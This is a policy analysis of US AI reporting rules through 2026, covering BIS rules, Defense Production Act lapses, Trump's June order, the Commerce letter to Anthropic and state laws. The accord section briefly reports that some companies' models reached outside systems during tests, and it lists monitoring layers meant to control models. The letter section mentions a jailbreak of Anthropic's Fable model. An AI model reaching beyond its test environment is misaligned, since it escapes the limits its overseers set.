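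Published summaries do not establish the rule's status. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg did not mention it among short-term, long-term, completed or withdrawn actions, but the firm was summarizing regulations that affect international trade, and a duty on American developers to report training runs would not obviously belong there. The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026) explains that the Federal Register version of the agenda includes only rules likely to have a significant effect on many small businesses and rules due for a periodic review. A rule for at most 15 companies with enormous computing budgets would be missing from that version even if BIS were working on it.

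Even the full online agenda is a cross-section of priorities and not a comprehensive list of rules, according to *Ten Thousand Commandments* (2026), an annual survey of federal regulation by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The survey also notes that agencies report withdrawn rules under "completed actions", alongside finalized ones. If the reporting rule is no longer on BIS's active list, BIS could therefore have withdrawn it or moved it to the long-term category, which covers actions more than 12 months away.

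The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*, which accompanied the 2026 agenda, is better evidence of what BIS wanted. In it, BIS named three priorities: replacing Biden's chip-export framework, setting up a process for adding copper products to tariffs, and loosening export controls on drones. BIS also planned changes to its industrial-base regulations, which would have contained the AI reporting rule, but the only change it named was the copper process. Two years after proposing the reporting rule, BIS did not count it among its most important work, though this does not prove that BIS had abandoned it.

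### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's chip-export framework, the AI Diffusion Rule, shows what might have happened if Biden's officials had finished the reporting rule. BIS issued the framework as an interim final rule in January 2025, days before Biden left office. An agency can put such a rule into effect without first proposing it, and takes comments afterward. The framework set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and introduced the first export controls on AI model weights. These controls covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, almost exactly the threshold in the reporting duty.

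On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that Commerce had begun to rescind the rule (Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025)). BIS told its enforcement officers not to enforce it and promised to formalize the rescission in the Federal Register, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS took 18 months to do so. In August 2026, Miller & Chevalier (2026) was still advising clients that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations and that BIS was only declining to enforce it.

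BIS finally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, including the control on model weights. It kept some parts, such as a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on chips made abroad with American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) pointed out that the long delay had left companies unsure which parts of the rule were still valid, especially the provisions that restated earlier BIS guidance.

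The regulation BIS used to rescind the Diffusion Rule was also not the one it had planned. In its 2026 priorities, BIS had promised to rescind the rule in a measure that would help American technology spread abroad. The regulation that rescinded it in November had a different docket number and mainly added restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the new regulation, did not mention the Diffusion Rule.

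Of the two Biden rules, only the Diffusion Rule was law, so BIS had to amend the Code of Federal Regulations to remove it. Until then, a company that ignored the rule was relying on the government's promise not to enforce it. The reporting rule was still a draft, which BIS could abandon by doing nothing, so the lack of a withdrawal notice is weak evidence of the administration's intentions.

A finished reporting rule would have been harder to remove, but the Diffusion Rule suggests that this would not have ensured its enforcement. BIS could have announced within weeks that it would not enforce the reporting requirements and formally repealed them later. Some companies might have kept filing to be safe, but most would probably have stopped, since the reports cost money and the only agency entitled to them had said it did not want them.

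### What the government was not told

If BIS had put the rule into force by April 2025, companies would have faced seven quarterly filing dates by early December 2026, the last on October 15. At each one, BIS would have learned which large training runs and computing clusters companies planned for the next six months, and it would have asked follow-up questions about security and red-team results. All this would have been confidential, so the public would have learned little, but officials would have had comparable information from every company above the threshold, including those that preferred not to talk to the government.

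The number of models that have passed 10^26 operations since the revocation is uncertain, partly because developers seldom publish the figures and partly because the reports that would have given officials a count did not continue. In September 2024, BIS thought that virtually no model in use had reached the threshold. Simple arithmetic shows how quickly that could change. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI training chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers commonly used for training. A cluster of 200,000 such chips therefore has a theoretical capacity of 2 × 10^20 operations per second, twice the hardware threshold. If it trains a model for 90 days at 40 percent of capacity, the total is:

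2 × 10^20 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10^26 operations

That is six times the reporting threshold. AI companies were running clusters of this size by 2025, so the leading developers have almost certainly crossed the threshold several times. Biden aimed the reporting duty at future models, and it would have begun to matter around when Trump ended it.

The loss is easy to exaggerate, because the rule would not have let BIS stop a training run and its schedule could have missed short ones. Officials can also learn a good deal from voluntary testing and the press. But companies choose what to share voluntarily, and they have the least reason to share unannounced plans or unfixed security weaknesses.

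### The DPA lapses, returns and reaches Anthropic

The revocation did not change the DPA, but Congress let most of the statute expire on September 30, 2025, amid a debate over its scope and possible reforms (Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*). Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the few provisions that have no expiry date, and section 705 is not among them. For about six weeks that fall, until Congress acted, Commerce therefore lacked the statutory power behind the reporting duty, and BIS could not have used section 705 to demand new reports even if Trump had kept the 2023 order.

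Congress revived the Act in November 2025, at first only until January 30, 2026. In December it extended the Act to September 30, 2026, in the annual defense policy law. The previous renewal had been for about six years.

The Pentagon then threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that officials gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, they might declare it a supply-chain risk, or invoke the DPA and use its software anyway. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the same account and explains that the dispute arose because Anthropic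 did not want the military to use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On the day of the deadline, Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) still described the use of the Act as a threat.

Hegseth was threatening a much greater intrusion than Biden's reporting duty, which made companies describe their models and safeguards but let them keep both. The Pentagon wanted to override limits that Anthropic had placed on the use of its product. To do that, it would probably have needed the power in Title I to make companies accept and prioritize government contracts, rather than the power in section 705 to collect information. Rozenshtein argues that whether this would be legal depends on exactly what the government demands, and that the statute's ambiguities help both sides.

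The threat is hard to reconcile with the Republican objection of 2024 that AI companies had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. By February 2026 a Republican administration thought one company's model was so important to the military that it considered taking it by compulsion. The threat does not settle the earlier argument about section 705, since an official's threat is not a legal precedent.

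Some in Congress wanted to narrow Title I. The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, which the House Financial Services Committee approved 41 to 0 on April 15, would extend the statute to September 2031. It would also let the president use the Title I priority power only to deal with a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Under the bill, the Pentagon could not have used the power against Anthropic merely by arguing that national defense required it. The Congressional Research Service reported that the bill had no Senate companion by mid-August.

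Congress instead turned to another short extension. In early August, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) drafted a stopgap spending bill with a section extending the DPA, alongside other extensions that ran to December 11, 2026. Large majorities in both chambers passed the stopgap, and Trump signed it on September 2 (GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026)). The DPA therefore probably remains in force until December 11, when Commerce would again lose its power to demand reports under section 705 unless Congress renews the act.

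## Later federal measures and the debate over executive action, 2026

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release. This was only a partial return to the earlier policy, although PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) described it as "a full circle". The administration resumed examining these frontier models but did not restore the reporting duty. Its new measures relied on the companies' consent or on export law, and none used the DPA.

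### The order of June 2, 2026

Trump had planned to sign a broader version at an event with technology executives on May 21, but cancelled because he disliked the text. He told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China (PBS). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The final version cut the government's review period from a proposed 90 days to 30, according to Taft's note to clients, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

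The result was Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under section 3, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have cyber capabilities above a classified threshold, which makes them "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. The public release may come later still, although news reports often describe the 30 days as running up to it.

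A developer can also decline to take part. The order states that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. That list does not include reporting, so Commerce could send AI developers a new survey under section 705 of the DPA without contradicting the order.

Trump's order sets a capability threshold, as critics of the BIS rule had wanted, but the threshold covers only cyber capabilities, and developers cannot look it up. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch its errors. It also notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It recommends that federally funded research centers check the assessments and that NIST publish the criteria. These are sensible suggestions,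 and the first would not require the government to publish anything that helps an attacker.

Agencies finished the framework in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On August 4, officials reviewed it with more than a dozen companies in a closed meeting. 高 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the framework applied only to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private (*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). The White House had still not published it by September 10 (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). BIS, by contrast, had published its draft rule in the Federal Register, where companies could object to the definition of "training".

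### The letter to Anthropic

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

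The government was reacting to a reported jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration, which exposed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It also noted that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its account suggests that voluntary testing gave a developer little protection from a sudden government order.

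Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds Commerce cited. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The other was a regulation about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence, which applies to particular countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown called a worldwide requirement on that basis "without precedent". It also doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export, and a bill to give BIS authority over remote access was still pending. A customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

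This legal theory was bolder than the one behind the reporting duty. In June 2026, Commerce used a power over exports to take a product, in effect, off the domestic market, while the dispute over section 705 was about how much information the government could demand under a power to collect it.

On June 26, Commerce let selected US organizations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls entirely. *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes Lutnick as saying that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and on the release of future models, and inform it of "any malicious activity". Commerce thus obtained a reporting promise from one company without a published rule.

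That same month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Yicai that the White House was running a soft compliance system, in which the program is voluntary in name but a company cannot refuse once officials see a national security risk. The letter to Anthropic supports that reading, though two cases in one month are not enough to tell how officials will treat every developer.

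### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control that the companies agreed to: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

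The accord creates no legal requirement, though its text allows that laws or regulations might eventually follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump described the accord as "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". Under its four layers, the internal and external auditors report to the company's board, and no layer requires a report to the government.

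Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then moved a little closer to a reporting duty. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". In December the six signatories accepted their first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published roadmap for technical controls as due by December 31, and minimum internal standards and, if possible, a meeting of the board committee by January 31, 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

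### How the measures compare

| Measure | Does it bind? | What triggers it? | What does the government learn? | Who can end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 reporting duty | Yes | Training above 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second | Training plans, clusters, security, protection of weights, red-team results | The president, by revoking the order; BIS, by sending no more surveys |
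| June 2026 order | No | The NSA's finding that a model exceeds a classified cyber threshold | Whatever its own tests show in up to 30 days | The president; any developer, for its own models |
| June 2026 export letter | Yes, but only Anthropic | Commerce's judgment of a security risk | What a license application discloses; later, what Anthropic agreed to share | Commerce, as it did after 18 days; a court |
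| September 2026 accord | No | Training or deploying frontier models | Nothing that the text requires | Any signatory, by leaving or ignoring it |

Under the June order, officials who can run a model can test it themselves, whereas under the 2023 duty BIS had to take a company's red-team results largely on trust. But the BIS rule could have given officials months of warning before a large training run began. Under Trump's order, the government might first hear of a model when it is nearly ready for release, and only if the developer volunteers it. Officials also cannot learn who owns the large clusters or how well a company guards its weights by testing a finished model.

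Comparable reports from every developer might also have helped in June, when Anthropic's main defense was that rival models could do what the jailbroken Fable had done. Red-team results from all the leading companies would have given Commerce some basis for checking that claim before it sent the letter, though it might have sent it anyway.

### Was the order the mistake?

In a passage reproduced in R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer told the Washington Examiner that "the White House should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree." On this view, an order is easy to cancel and gives the other party a grievance.

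The main argument for the order is speed. BIS sent its survey 88 days after Biden signed the order. Congress has been much slower, even after AI became a more urgent subject. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. In 2023, the government had no other realistic way to get the information the survey sought within a year.

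Supporters can also argue that parts of the 2023 order survived, such as the rules on agencies' own use of AI, which Trump's officials rewrote but did not abolish. But most of what survived did not require compelling private companies, so this argument offers little support for the reporting duty.

Thierer is right that the order made the reporting duty easy to revoke, since Trump needed only one line in a list, but that does not explain why he wanted to revoke it. President Obama's 2012 order delegating DPA powers has survived three changes of president because none of his successors had a reason to revoke it. Trump's 2026 measures are open to much the same objection as the order he revoked. 高 reported that, before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking for clear, transparent rules in place of its shifting instructions, and for a federal framework passed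 by Congress. This is nearly Thierer's complaint with the parties reversed, and both parties seem to object to governing AI by executive action mainly when the other holds the White House.

The fate of the AI Diffusion Rule suggests that Commerce could not have saved the reporting duty by finishing its rule sooner. A rule finished late in 2024 would also have been exposed to the Congressional Review Act, which lets a new Congress cancel regulations from roughly the last months of the old one by simple majority, with the president's signature. The agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law authorizes it. BIS proposed its rule in September 2024, when that period had already begun, so the new Republican majorities could have cancelled a final version issued in December and barred Commerce from trying again. To avoid this, BIS would have had to finish the rule by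 about that summer.

The lack of bipartisan support explains more. No Republican leader had a stake in the reporting duty in January 2025. An order with support from both parties might have survived, and even a regulation probably would not have been enforced without it. But Biden's officials could not have won that support simply by drafting the measure differently. Republican interest in oversight grew in 2026, when models became capable of serious hacking, and officials had no such incidents to show Congress in 2023.

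Representative Jay Obernolte's record suggests that some Republicans still cared which legal instrument was used to require AI reporting. In 2024 he told Commerce that the DPA was meant for munitions. In July 2026 he sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, which included independent audits and, as he put it in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), "timely reporting of serious safety incidents". He may have changed his mind about the danger, or he may have objected all along to the statute Biden used more than to reporting itself. Either way, he might have supported legislation on reporting even if he would not support an executive order.

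### The state laws

While the federal government relied on voluntary measures, states made some reporting compulsory. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. AEI calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up.

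California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the closest state law to the federal reporting duty and uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. They must also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither law requires developers to give advance notice of a training run or list their computing clusters, so state officials will learn more about incidents than about companies' development plans.

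A president cannot revoke a state law, because only a legislature or a court can remove the duties it imposes. In December 2025, however, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and raised the possibility of using federal grants to discourage states from enforcing them. The greater threat to these laws is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws.

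AI companies disagree about whether federal rules should override state AI laws. OpenAI wants one national standard. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the company's June proposal for a "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt rules that states had already passed or were considering. Anthropic opposes overriding the state laws unless the federal replacement is at least as strong. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked senators to leave states free to go further and to make independent audits mandatory. In its letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". The September accord, signed 13 days later, did not resolve that objection.

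### The bills in Congress

Three federal proposals were under discussion in December 2026: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

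The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a general reporting law. The July version would have required larger developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and publish information about their models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is no longer a formal sponsor, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go much further than Biden did, by requiring developers to get approval before releasing advanced models. Applicants would have to disclose a good deal about their models, so reporting would become part of licensing. Hashim and colleagues argue that the act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Their description fits June 2026, when officials decided who could use two companies' models, but the administration's own order disclaims any licensing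 requirement.

Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act would give the government the most information. Evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require developers to stay within limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". It could hardly enforce those limits without knowing about developers' computing power and training plans, which were central subjects of the 2023 reporting duty. Nobody has described any of the three bills as bringing back the BIS rule itself.

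All three bills will expire if they have not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. To become law, they need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Only the SAFE AI Act has backers in both parties, with a single Republican among them.

A statute would protect mandatory reporting from revocation by order, but Congress or a later administration could still weaken it. Congress could underfund the regulator, the Commerce secretary could delay the implementing rules, and officials could decline to enforce them, as BIS did with the Diffusion Rule. A statute with an expiry date could also lapse, as the DPA did in 2025. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the secretary emergency powers to halt models, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If it became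 law in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, less than five months before the next presidential inauguration.
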